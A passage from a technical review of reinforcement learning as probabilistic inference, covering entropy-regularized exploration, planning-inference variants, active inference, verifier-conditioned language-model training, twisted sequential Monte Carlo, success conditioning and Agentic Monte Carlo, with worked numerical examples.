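The method can be rewritten with a separate temperature for each state and action, equal to σ / √(−2 log λ), which sets the size of both an optimism bonus and an entropy bonus. Where the agent is certain of the reward, the temperature is zero and the agent has no reason to act randomly. Soft actor-critic instead uses the same temperature everywhere. K-learning is, apart from small additional terms, the case in which all the temperatures must be equal.

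When the dynamics are also unknown, Tarbouriech and colleagues convert uncertainty about transitions into extra uncertainty about rewards. They prove that VAPOR's regret, averaged over the agent's prior, is at most proportional to L√(SAT), up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, L the episode length and T the total number of steps. The best known bounds for K-learning and Thompson sampling are the same, so these bounds do not show which of the three methods has the lowest regret.

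Three experiments compare them in practice:

- On grids of 10 × 10 cells with random rewards, VAPOR's visiting probabilities looked similar to the average of 1,000 Thompson samples, which estimates the target directly.
- On DeepSea, over ten random seeds, VAPOR needed the fewest episodes as the grid grew, ahead of Thompson sampling, K-learning and another method based on random perturbations.
- On 57 Atari games with five seeds, the team used a simplified version, VAPOR-lite, with neural networks. It reached the peak score of a standard actor-critic agent in about half as many game frames. Against the same agent with a fixed entropy bonus, it needed about two-thirds as many.

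VAPOR-lite sets its temperatures equal to the estimated uncertainties instead of optimizing them, and its entropy bonus covers only the choice of action, not the choice of which states to visit. The Atari result therefore supports the practical method (an uncertainty bonus plus entropy where the agent is uncertain) more directly than it supports the redefined event.

### Entropy can outweigh reward

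*VIREL* (Fellows, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) raises an objection that applies even when the agent knows everything about its environment. An agent that maximizes reward plus entropy has a random policy at any positive temperature. Always taking the most probable action after training with entropy removes the randomness, but that action can be the wrong one.

In their example, action 2 gives a reward of 1. Action 1 gives nothing and leads to a state with k further actions, all of them also worthless. Maximizing reward means taking action 2. An undiscounted agent with an entropy bonus, however, takes action 1 with probability

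k / (k + exp(1 / α))

At α = 1, the worthless action has probability 52% for k = 3 and 79% for k = 10, making it the most probable. At α = 0.1, action 2 remains the most probable until k exceeds about 22,000. The safe temperature thus depends on how many worthless choices the environment contains, which the designer may not know in advance.

A KL penalty with a uniform prior would avoid this failure, as in the earlier choice between stopping and taking one more step. The agent then takes action 2 with probability 73% at α = 1, whatever k is. But the penalty does not prevent a related failure. Suppose one action gives 0.5 immediately, and the other leads to ten actions, of which one gives 1 and the rest give nothing. The second route is better, but at α = 1 its soft value is only log(0.9 + 0.1e) = 0.16, because the agent expects to choose badly among the ten. It therefore takes the first action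 58% of the time. At α = 0.1, the soft value is 0.77 and the agent takes the better route 94% of the time.

Fellows and colleagues put the optimality variable on a single decision instead of a whole trajectory. A neural network Q(s, a) estimates the ordinary expected return, without any entropy from later steps, and the policy is proportional to exp(Q(s, a) / ε). The temperature ε is the network's *Bellman error*, which measures how far Q is, on average, from satisfying the ordinary Bellman equation for that policy. The agent explores while this error is large and always takes the best action once it reaches zero. In the counterexample, Q is 1 for the good action and 0 for the worthless one, whatever k is.

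The objective they maximize is

E[ Q(s, a) / ε + H(π(· | s)) ]

where the average is over stored states and the policy's actions. Its two alternating steps form an actor-critic algorithm. The E-step fits the policy to the current Q, and the M-step adjusts the Q network, mostly by reducing its Bellman error. MPO does the reverse and fits its policy in the M-step. Under the assumptions that the network can represent the true values and that these have a single maximum, the team proves that maximizing the objective gives an optimal policy.

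They tested two versions on simulated robots with five random seeds. One kept a fixed entropy weight, and the other estimated ε, the adaptive temperature, from stored data. The second performed poorly and was unstable until they multiplied ε by a factor based on the average reward. On simple tasks, both versions did about as well as soft actor-critic and DDPG. On a humanoid with 17 action dimensions and a four-legged robot with 8, DDPG learned nothing useful, and both versions clearly outperformed soft actor-critic. The fixed-weight version also matched soft actor-critic with two critic networks on an easier task and beat it on the humanoids.

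The fixed-weight version also won, so the experiments give more evidence about ordinary values than about the adaptive temperature. They fit the hypothesis that counting future entropy hurts when there are many poor actions, but they did not cover the range of temperatures needed to test it directly. Tuning the temperature automatically would still leave entropy in soft actor-critic's final policy.

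The Bellman error is also the wrong measure for guiding exploration. In the bandit example, an agent that has tried only the familiar actions can predict all its stored rewards perfectly. Its estimated error is then zero, so it stops exploring even though it knows nothing about action 2. O'Donoghue and colleagues list VIREL among the methods their objection applies to.

### Planning as a separate type of inference

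Suppose an agent watches a coin land and then calls it. The optimality variable equals 1 with probability 1 if the call is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. A policy that looks at the coin is always right, so the variable always equals 1. A plan fixed in advance is right half the time, so the variable equals 1 with probability 0.6. The number an inference method computes depends on what it sums over and what it maximizes.

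Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, noticed that researchers use "planning as inference" for several such calculations. They wrote each one as the same optimization over a distribution q on states and actions. The objective has an energy term, which is the same in every case and measures how well q agrees with the dynamics and the rewards, plus an entropy term, which differs:

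| Type of inference | What it computes | Entropy term | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | sum over all state and action sequences | H(s₁) + ∑ₜ H(sₜ₊₁, aₜ given sₜ) | 1.2 |
| Planning | best policy, summed over states | H(s₁) + ∑ₜ H(sₜ₊₁ given sₜ, aₜ) | 1.0 |
| Marginal MAP | best fixed plan, summed over states | entropy of all states given all actions | 0.6 |
| Marginal, uniform prior | average over all action sequences | marginal term minus log n per step | 0.6 |
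| MAP (*maximum a posteriori*) | single most probable trajectory | 0 | 0.5 |

The last column gives each quantity for the coin before taking the logarithm. With ten tosses and a call after each, the planning value is still 1, while the value of the best fixed plan falls to 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006.

The planning term leaves out the entropy of the actions, because the agent chooses them and gains nothing from spreading its choices. It keeps the entropy of the next state, which the environment determines. As a result, a backward pass takes the maximum of the messages over actions, βₜ(s) = maxₐ βₜ(s, a), instead of their prior-weighted average.

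Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that marginal MAP never gives a higher value than planning, and that neither MAP nor marginal inference with a uniform prior gives a higher value than marginal MAP. They therefore expect marginal MAP to be the best of the older types of inference for planning, but it is intractable even in problems small enough for a table, where planning inference is easy. If every action has a single outcome and the starting state is known, MAP, marginal MAP and planning all give the same value, so the choice among these three matters only when the environment is random.

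### Where Levine's method falls

Planning inference does not by itself remove the optimism about luck. For the gamble, it compares 0.505 with 0.25 and always gambles. To control this, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues multiply the reward by a risk parameter λ, and let the weight α of the policy's entropy vary separately. The agent maximizes

(1/λ) log E[ exp( λ ( R(τ) − α ∑ₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ) ) ]

The familiar methods correspond to particular settings:

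| Risk parameter λ | Entropy weight α | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / α | positive | marginal inference, which is exact conditioning |
| approaching 0 | positive | Levine's variational method with fixed dynamics |
| positive | 0 | planning inference with a preference for risk |
| approaching 0 | 0 | ordinary expected reward |

In exact conditioning, a single number sets both the agent's appetite for risk and the randomness of its policy. Levine's variational method separates them. As λ approaches 0, the penalty for any departure of q from the true dynamics grows without limit, which forces q to match them. Levine imposes this same restriction by hand, so his method is a legitimate member of the family. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues object to his use of MAP inference for ordinary planning, which is exact only in deterministic environments and which he does not correct for random ones.

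When α and λ both approach zero, the optimization becomes a linear program already used to solve Markov decision processes. So in a problem with few states, planning inference gives the same answers as value iteration. It is useful for large problems whose state has many parts, each depending on a few others. For these, *value belief propagation* (VBP) adapts belief propagation by changing the weights of its entropy terms.

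### Planning tests by degree of randomness

To see when the type of inference matters, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues generated 5,000 random problems and measured the randomness of each by its *normalized entropy*, which is 0 if every action has a single outcome and 1 if all outcomes are equally likely. The problems were small enough for them to compute most of the quantities exactly.

In highly random problems, VBP estimated the best achievable value more accurately and chose better next actions than every older type of inference, including those computed exactly. In nearly deterministic problems, exact MAP and exact marginal MAP were better because VBP's approximation errors outweighed its advantage. Marginal inference estimated the value badly, but it still chose good actions when randomness was low because its estimate then differed from the true value only by a constant.

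In another test, the agent could give up reward to make its environment require less reacting. VBP gave up nothing and earned the full reward of 1. SOGBOFA-LC*, which approximates marginal MAP, gave up reward and earned 0.33, even though it replanned at every step. Replanning lets such a method respond to what has already happened, but the method still undervalues situations in which it will need to respond later.

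The last test used six domains from a 2011 international planning competition, with ten problems in each and 30 simulations per problem:

| Domains | Normalized entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| four nearly deterministic domains | below 0.05 | VBP competitive with the best older methods |
| Game of Life | 0.18 on average | VBP clearly ahead of SOGBOFA-LC |
| SysAdmin | 0.23 on average | VBP clearly ahead of SOGBOFA-LC |

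SOGBOFA-LC is a strong baseline, since the approach came second in the 2018 competition. The pattern of results agrees with the theory, but none of the competition problems is as random as the synthetic ones in which VBP did best. All these tests gave the planner the correct dynamics and rewards, so they provide no evidence about the exploration dispute.

### Active inference

*Active inference* is a theory from neuroscience in which one objective governs both how an agent acts and how it learns a model of the world. Levine's model treats reward as the log-likelihood of optimality, an event the agent treats as observed. Active inference instead encodes reward in a fixed distribution over outcomes that represents the agent's preferences, with log-probability r / α plus a constant. The agent scores a course of action by how well the expected outcomes match these preferences, plus the information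 it expects to gain.

The information term gives the agent a reason to explore. In the bandit example, trying action 2 settles a 50–50 question, which gives log 2, or 0.69 nats, of information. This counts as 0.69α in units of reward. An agent that adds this to the average reward of 0 and takes the highest-scoring action therefore tries action 2 only if α is above 1.44. The theory does not specify α, the amount of reward that one nat of information should count for.

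In *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) ask what that rate would have to be. They compare active inference with control as inference, their name for Levine's approach, and with Bayes-UCBVI, a method that explores by acting on optimistic estimates of value. The agents hold the same beliefs about the transitions. Bayes-UCBVI and the greedy form of active inference, which always takes the highest-scoring action, differ only in the term that drives exploration. The main text compares the agents using regret theorems and has no experiments.

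With a fixed temperature, the regret of both active inference and control as inference provably grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Both agents choose every action with at least some minimum probability, so they never stop making mistakes. This growth comes from the randomness of their choices and would occur however much the agents knew.

The greedy form avoids those mistakes but can fail in another way. The error in an estimated value shrinks like 1/√n after n visits, while the information gained from one more visit shrinks like 1/n. After 10,000 visits, the error is of order 1/100 and the information gain of order 1/10,000. If early bad luck makes the best action look poor, the bonus soon becomes too small to bring the agent back, and the agent never collects the data that would correct its estimate. In a problem with only four states and two actions, Kandemir and Çelikok prove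 that the agent abandons the best action with probability at least 1/24. Greedy control as inference has no bonus and fails in the same way.

K-learning's bonus also shrinks like 1/n, but it is divided by the temperature α, so lowering α over the episodes increases the bonus's weight. Kandemir and Çelikok group K-learning and VAPOR as methods that repair control as inference by adding uncertainty, with guarantees that hold on average over a prior. They also cite a 2026 method, EUBRL, whose guarantee holds with high probability in every environment.

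Their own fix takes the square root of the information gain and multiplies it by the range of possible values and a logarithmic factor. The regret of this *calibrated* active inference grows only as the square root of the number of steps. But for a fixed reward function, its upper bound on regret is larger than that of Bayes-UCBVI by a factor of the square root of the number of states an action can lead to. If an action can lead to 100 states, the bound is ten times larger. So information gain is a sound reason to explore, though it has no advantage over uncertainty about value.

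The comparison changes if an adversary sees the agent's data before each episode and chooses the reward function accordingly. Bayes-UCBVI's estimates are reliable for any goal fixed beforehand, but the adversary can pick a goal for which the past data are misleading, and the regret then grows almost in proportion to the number of episodes. Information about the transitions is useful for every goal, and the regret of calibrated active inference with a uniform prior still grows with the square root of the number of episodes, though it depends more strongly on the number of states. Kandemir and Çelikok note that this situation includes agents that set their own goals from experience.

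Their results are recent and rest on long proofs. They disclose that AI systems contributed at every stage and found the counterexamples behind the lower bounds, and they say they repeatedly checked the work themselves.

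## Verified answers and tool-using agents, 2023 to 2026

In most of the problems so far, the optimality variable O could not be observed. In some language-model tasks, however, a program can check the response by comparing a maths answer with the known solution or running generated code against tests. If O = 1 means that the response passed, O is observable and its definition needs no reward scale.

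### A passed test as the optimality variable

A *verifier* is a program that checks a response y to a prompt x and returns v(x, y) = 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If its verdict is the optimality variable, the likelihood is v itself, and Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x, O = 1) = p₀(y | x) v(x, y) / Z(x)

The evidence Z(x) is the base model's success rate on prompt x. The posterior is the base model conditioned on success, so failed responses get probability zero and the others keep their relative probabilities. In an example from Dymetman's *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the base model gives five responses probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. The success rate is 0.5, so the posterior gives the correct responses probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

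Conditioning on success multiplies the probability of every correct response by 1 / Z(x), where Z(x) is the base model's success rate. The KL divergence of the posterior from the base model is therefore −log Z(x), which is 0.7 nats at a success rate of 50% and 3.0 nats at 5%. Dymetman shows that every other distribution that always succeeds has a higher divergence from the base model.

Rejection sampling draws exactly from this posterior by discarding the failures. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) describes a training method that uses this filter and follows Dayan and Hinton's EM approach, with a binary optimality variable. The E-step samples responses to maths and coding problems from the current model and keeps the correct ones, and the M-step fine-tunes the model on them. If the M-step fitted the posterior exactly, a second round would change nothing, because every response would already be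 correct.

Reinforcement learning usually treats the verdict as a reward r of 0 or 1 and subtracts a KL penalty. The corresponding likelihood is graded:

p(O = 1 | x, y) = exp( (r − 1) / α )

A correct response then has likelihood 1 and a wrong one exp(−1 / α), which is 0.7% at α = 0.2. Conditioning multiplies the odds of success by exp(1 / α), or 148. For a base model that succeeds 5% of the time, the odds rise from 1 : 19 to 148 : 19, and the success rate rises to 89%:

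| α | Success rate | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 89% | 2.31 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 2.99 |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 3.00 |

Dymetman also solves for the temperature that gives a chosen success rate μ:

1 / α = log( μ / (1 − μ) ) + log( (1 − Z) / Z )

A target of 90% requires α = 0.45 if the base model succeeds half the time and α = 0.23 if it succeeds one time in ten. He suggests choosing μ, which has a clear meaning, and estimating Z by running the verifier on samples from the base model. Using one temperature for a whole training set still gives uneven results. At α = 0.2, a prompt with a base success rate of 50% reaches 99%, but a prompt with a base rate of 0.1% reaches only 13%.

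### Many correct answers

With a binary reward, all correct responses earn the maximum reward. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that maximizing this reward means maximizing the total probability of correct responses, and that the gradient does not control how the policy divides that probability among them. In the five-response example, always writing the first response earns the same reward as sampling from the posterior. Adding the KL penalty makes the optimum unique, and as the temperature approaches zero, this optimum approaches the base model conditioned on success. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) proposes this distribution as the ideal target for a model trained with a verifier.

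Trained models fall short of exact conditioning, which would preserve the base model's relative probabilities among correct answers. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, draws several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), a Qwen-2.5 model's correct answers were less varied after GRPO than before it, by three measures and on all six problem sets. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, one of the measures fell from 0.59 to 0.38.

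Dymetman attributes the loss partly to what the network can represent. A network can easily write one correct response every time, because it only has to memorize a single sequence of tokens. Matching the posterior requires the right probabilities at every point where correct responses branch, and for some verifiers no standard language model can do this. Training then leads to the closest policy the network can represent, and at a low temperature wrong responses account for most of the divergence. For example, suppose one policy for the five-response problem is 93% correct and close to the posterior's spread, while another is 98% correct but writes the third response 88% of the time. Below a temperature of about 0.064, the second policy scores better on the KL-regularized objective.

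He tested this on sequences of three tokens from a three-token vocabulary. A sequence was correct if its first and last tokens matched, but the policy chose the third token based only on the second. At α = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token. At α = 0.1, it put 97% on a single sequence. The trained policy's total variation distance from the posterior (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) levelled off near 0.67 at low temperatures, although a policy of the same type could reach about 0.37.

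Minimizing the KL divergence in the opposite direction, of the posterior from the policy, keeps the variety but yields lower accuracy. In the same experiment, the best policy by that measure was correct only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model. Even a policy able to represent the posterior collapsed at low temperatures when Dymetman trained it from the base model by exact gradient steps, so limited capacity was not the only cause of collapse.

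### Mistaken verdicts

If the verifier makes mistakes, O = 1 means only that it accepted the response, not that the response is correct. Suppose 5% of the base model's responses are correct and the verifier wrongly accepts 10% of the others. It accepts 14.5% of all responses, and about a third of those are correct. If it instead wrongly rejects a random 10% of correct responses, it does less harm, because the evidence falls to 4.5% but the posterior is unchanged.

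*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports an experiment that added such errors during GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 48.4% with a clean verifier, 47.8% with 10% false rejections and 46.8% with 10% false acceptances. The order agrees with the calculation, but the losses are much smaller than in the 5% example. False acceptances matter less when the model often succeeds, because there are fewer wrong responses to accept.

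### Twist functions

Filtering complete responses is wasteful when success is rare. Sampling from the posterior one token at a time requires the backward message for each partial response, which is the expected future likelihood under the base model. With a verifier, this is the probability that the base model would succeed by continuing from that partial response.

Suppose the base model starts a solution with algebra 20% of the time and with a guess 80% of the time. It succeeds 20% of the time after algebra and 1.25% of the time after a guess, so its overall success rate is 4% + 1% = 5%. Under the posterior, 4% / 5% = 80% of solutions start with algebra.

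Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a neural network to estimate this message, which they call a *twist function*. They use it in *sequential Monte Carlo*, a sampling method that works on many partial responses in parallel:

1. Extend each partial response by one token drawn from the base model.
2. Multiply its weight by the ratio of the new twist value to the old one.
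3. Draw a new set of partial responses in proportion to the weights, so that promising ones are copied and poor ones disappear.

The last step uses the true likelihood of the complete response instead of the twist, so the estimate of the evidence is unbiased even if the twists are poor, though they make it noisier. If the program can read the base model's token probabilities, it can also multiply them by the twists before drawing each token, which makes better use of the samples.

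Zhao and colleagues learn the twists by minimizing the KL divergence of the posterior over partial responses from the network's approximation, separately for each length. The update raises the twist on partial responses sampled from the posterior and lowers it on those sampled from the current approximation. They chose this direction of the divergence to make early errors less likely to eliminate partial responses that could still succeed. Other methods train the network to predict whether the base model's completions will meet the condition, or to satisfy the soft Bellman equation.

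This requires samples from the posterior. Rejection sampling supplies them when the condition is pass or fail and the base model passes often enough. When the condition is a star rating, a method that takes less computation is to draw a review from the base model and then draw its rating from the classifier's probabilities. The review is then an exact posterior sample for that rating. The experiments included generating reviews with a chosen sentiment, filling in missing text and sampling undesirable outputs for safety training.

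### Measuring the distance to the posterior

The training objective isn't enough to measure how close a fine-tuned model is to its target posterior, because the log evidence, log Z, is unknown. Zhao and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo to bound log Z. On average, an ordinary run gives a lower bound, and a run that includes one exact posterior sample, copied at every resampling step, gives an upper bound. The bounds tighten as the number of parallel responses grows. Once log Z is tightly bounded, the researchers can estimate the divergence between the model and the posterior in both directions.

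Both directions of the KL divergence are useful. Suppose a fine-tuned model writes the three correct responses from the earlier example with probabilities 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, instead of the posterior's 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The model's divergence from the posterior, which KL-regularized training minimizes, is 0.72. The posterior's divergence from the model is larger, at 1.54, because the model almost never writes two responses that should be common. Zhao and colleagues recommend the second divergence for detecting such missing responses in models trained with algorithms such as PPO.

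### Transcripts with tool outputs

An agent that uses tools writes a command, receives the result and continues. Its transcript therefore mixes tokens that the model chose with text that a search engine, a program or a website returned. Training can change the probabilities of the model's tokens, but the tool outputs are part of the environment's dynamics, which training leaves unchanged. Conditioning a whole transcript on success changes the probabilities of both the model's tokens and the tool outputs.

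Suppose an agent has to fetch a document. A local archive contains it 30% of the time. A remote service responds 20% of the time, and always has the document when it does. The agent tries each source half the time, so it succeeds in 15% + 10% = 25% of runs. Of the successful runs, 60% used the archive and 40% used the service. The service responded in every successful run that used it.

A model fitted to entire successful transcripts also learns to predict that the service always responds. A developer can avoid this by training only on the tokens the model wrote, just as the variational method keeps the dynamics fixed. The agent then calls the service 40% of the time, and the service still responds to only 20% of those calls. The agent's success rate rises from 25% to 26%.

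Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, distinguishes the states visited in successful runs from the states that an imitator of those runs visits, because the imitator cannot reproduce their luck. In the example, 40% of successful runs include a response from the service, compared with 8% of the imitator's runs. His bound on the performance lost to imperfect training grows with the square root of the largest ratio between these frequencies, which is 5 here. When a language model only writes text, the ratio is 1.

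### What imitating success optimizes

Let π₀ be the policy that produced the runs, Q(s, a) its probability of eventual success after action a in state s, and V(s) its probability of success from s. Here Q and V are the backward messages themselves, not their logarithms, and the earlier formula for the posterior policy gives the *success-conditioned* policy:

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) Q(s, a) / V(s)

The update multiplies each action's probability by its success probability under the old policy, divided by the average success probability for the state. In the document example, the factor is 0.30 / 0.25 = 1.2 for the archive and 0.8 for the service. These factors use the service's true success rate, which counts its failures, so they do not overrate luck as the exponential likelihood did in the gamble.

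Russo proves that π₊ exactly solves an optimization problem of the kind behind TRPO and PPO, in which a policy improves as much as it can without moving too far from its predecessor. The quantity it maximizes is the first-order gain in success probability, meaning the average advantage of its actions in the states that the old policy visited. The limit on movement uses the *χ² divergence*:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = ∑ₐ π₀(a | s) ( π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) − 1 )²

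The limit equals the average *action-influence* over the states in successful runs, so the designer does not choose it. Action-influence is the variance of Q across the old policy's actions, divided by V².

Substituting π₊ into these definitions gives an equality in every state:

(average Q under π₊ − V) / V = χ²(π₊ ‖ π₀) = action-influence

In the document example, the variance of Q is 0.0025 and V² is 0.0625, so all three quantities are 4%, which matches the relative rise from 25% to 26%.

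The equality implies that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate from any state, but the improvement can be tiny. In Russo's example, two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. If the policy initially chooses each action half the time, one round of conditioning raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible gain. The policy barely changes in such cases, so a developer can detect the problem by comparing the old and new policies on the successful runs, without collecting new ones.

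The χ² limit also restricts rare actions more tightly than a KL limit does. If the old policy gives an action a small probability δ, a fixed χ² limit lets the new policy raise it to at most the order of √δ, whereas a fixed limit on the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one allows the order of 1 / log(1 / δ). If δ is one in a million, these are 0.001 and 0.07, before constant factors.

One small gradient step on fresh successful runs points in the same direction as the standard policy gradient. Many steps on the same runs move the model towards π₊ for the policy that produced those runs. The theorems assume exact conditioning, so they do not cover most effects of limited data or approximate networks.

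When the outcome is a score instead of a pass or fail, developers often count a run as successful if its score exceeds a threshold. This can reward luck. Suppose one action always scores 0.9 and another scores 1 or 0 with equal probability. With a threshold of 0.95, every successful run uses the second action, although its average score is 0.5.

Russo simulated a choice among 100 actions. One reliably scored about 0.9, while the other 99 averaged 0.5 and often had extreme scores. Moderately high thresholds worked much better than his unbiased alternative, which labels each run a success with probability equal to its score. Very high thresholds favoured the volatile actions and made the policy worse than before.

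### Values that assume the old policy

The value Q(s, a) assumes that the agent will go on to act as the old policy did. The new policy will choose differently, so these values can mislead it. Karwowski and Douglas (2026), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, call this *incoherence*. In their example, a runner in a mountain race chooses between a ridge and a slower forest path. The ridge later forks, and one branch leads to the finish and a certain win, while the other leads into a chasm. On the forest path, both later choices win with probability ¾.

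Under a uniform prior, a runner wins ½ of the time on the ridge and ¾ of the time in the forest, so the conditioned policy takes the ridge with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 40%. This is the correct posterior, because 40% of the races that random runners win start on the ridge. But the conditioned policy also avoids the chasm, so it wins every time it takes the ridge. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often it should take the ridge.

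Repeating the update, with each new policy as the next prior, corrects the values. The second round assigns the ridge its new value of 1:

| Rounds of conditioning | Probability of the ridge | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 40% | 85.0% |
| 2 | 47% | 86.8% |
| 3 | 54% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 90% | 97.5% |
| 20 | 99.4% | 99.8% |

Karwowski and Douglas prove that the one-step rule, in which k rounds of conditioning equal one round with the temperature divided by k, also holds over several steps if each action has only one possible outcome. For two rounds, the forest's weight becomes (¾)² = 0.5625 and the ridge's stays at ½, which again gives the ridge 47%. The equivalence fails in random environments, because conditioning twice squares an action's average success probability, whereas halving the temperature averages the squares, which favours actions with more variable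 outcomes. In their example, the two procedures choose an action with probabilities 41.0% and 41.2%.

They also state that every round raises the expected total reward, and that the process converges to an optimal policy if the initial prior gives every action some probability. This holds when each action has one outcome, but it can fail in a random environment. In the earlier gamble, one round of conditioning lowered the expected reward from −1.84 to −2.00. Each round still raises the probability that all the optimality variables equal 1. When the goal is to pass a test, this probability is the success rate, so maximizing it also maximizes the expected reward.

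Karwowski and Douglas measure a policy's incoherence as its KL divergence from a policy that chooses actions according to the first policy's soft values. On 140 small random decision problems, conditioning a uniform prior once tended to produce more incoherent policies in problems where acting greedily on the random policy's values was more often wrong (correlation 0.40). Over four rounds of conditioning, return rose as incoherence fell, with an average correlation of 0.98 within each problem. A high correlation is easy to obtain when two quantities change steadily over so few rounds, and they tested no neural networks.

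### Agentic Monte Carlo

Companies offer many of the strongest language models only as a paid service, which lets developers send prompts but not change the parameters. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) treat such a model as a fixed prior over an agent's trajectories. Their two-stage method, AMC, samples from the reward-tilted posterior without training the model.

In the first stage, the agent attempts training tasks, and a small open-weight model learns to predict the future reward from each step. This prediction approximates the soft value V, using an ordinary average in place of the logarithm of an average of exponentials. Because the training data include only the best of several attempts at each task, the estimates are likely to be too high for a typical run.

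In the second stage, the agent makes several attempts at a new task in parallel. After each step, the program multiplies each attempt's weight by

exp( ( V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁) + r(sₜ₋₁) ) / α )

At one or two preselected steps, AMC resamples its attempts in proportion to their weights, as in Zhao and colleagues' method. Unlike their improved proposals, AMC doesn't need the model's token probabilities. At the end, it returns the attempt with the highest reward.

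The selection is mild at α = 1, the setting used in the experiments. An attempt with a 90% chance of success is about 2.2 times as likely to be copied as one with a 10% chance.

Hwang and colleagues tested AMC on three simulated environments:

- WebShop, where the agent buys a product that matches a description;
- SciWorld, where it carries out science experiments described in text and earns partial credit for completed stages;
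- TextCraft, where it makes an item by combining others, as in Minecraft, and earns a reward only for the finished item.

The main baseline also made 15 attempts and returned the best, but without resampling. The table gives average scores over three trials, with the built-in reasoning of the OpenAI models switched off:

| Environment | Agent model | One attempt | Best of 15 | AMC, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
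| WebShop | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.159 | 0.562 | 0.625 |
| WebShop | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.013 | 0.311 | 0.347 |
| SciWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.102 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
| TextCraft | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
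| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Most of the improvement over a single attempt comes from making 15 attempts and keeping the best. AMC improves on this in eight of the nine rows. A version of sequential Monte Carlo that got its values by prompting a model, instead of training one, scored 0.580 on WebShop with the Llama agent.

AMC did worse than best-of-15 for GPT-5.1 on TextCraft. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the agent's attempts were already so good and so similar that the value model learned little from them, and AMC discarded some promising attempts. They prove that resampling with accurate values raises the average success rate in a simplified setting, but it does not necessarily raise the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. For example, if one of two attempts is certain to succeed and the other certain to fail, resampling at α = 1 loses the good one about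 7% of the time.

They also compared AMC with GRPO on SciWorld, using GRPO scores from an earlier paper. When both used the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, AMC overtook GRPO at 25 attempts. With GPT-5.1 as its agent, AMC needed only 5 attempts to beat a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, although that comparison also reflects the stronger agent. AMC ran on two workstation graphics cards while GRPO needed eight data-centre ones, but AMC has to make its extra attempts every time someone uses it.

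Hwang and colleagues describe AMC as simulating reinforcement learning. They include the environment's transition probabilities in the prior and condition on the whole trajectory. This exact conditioning matches the KL-regularized optimum only if each action has a single outcome. When tool outputs are random, AMC's target includes luckier outputs than a trained policy would encounter.

This optimism is harmless if the successful attempt is the final product. If one of 15 copies of the document-fetching agent happens to reach the remote service, the user gets the document. But if the agent has to repeat the successful actions in the real world, the service again responds only 20% of the time. AMC therefore assumes that the environment can run in parallel copies and that the program can duplicate an attempt partway through. A simulated shop allows this, but 15 copies of an agent buying from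 a real shop would place 15 orders.
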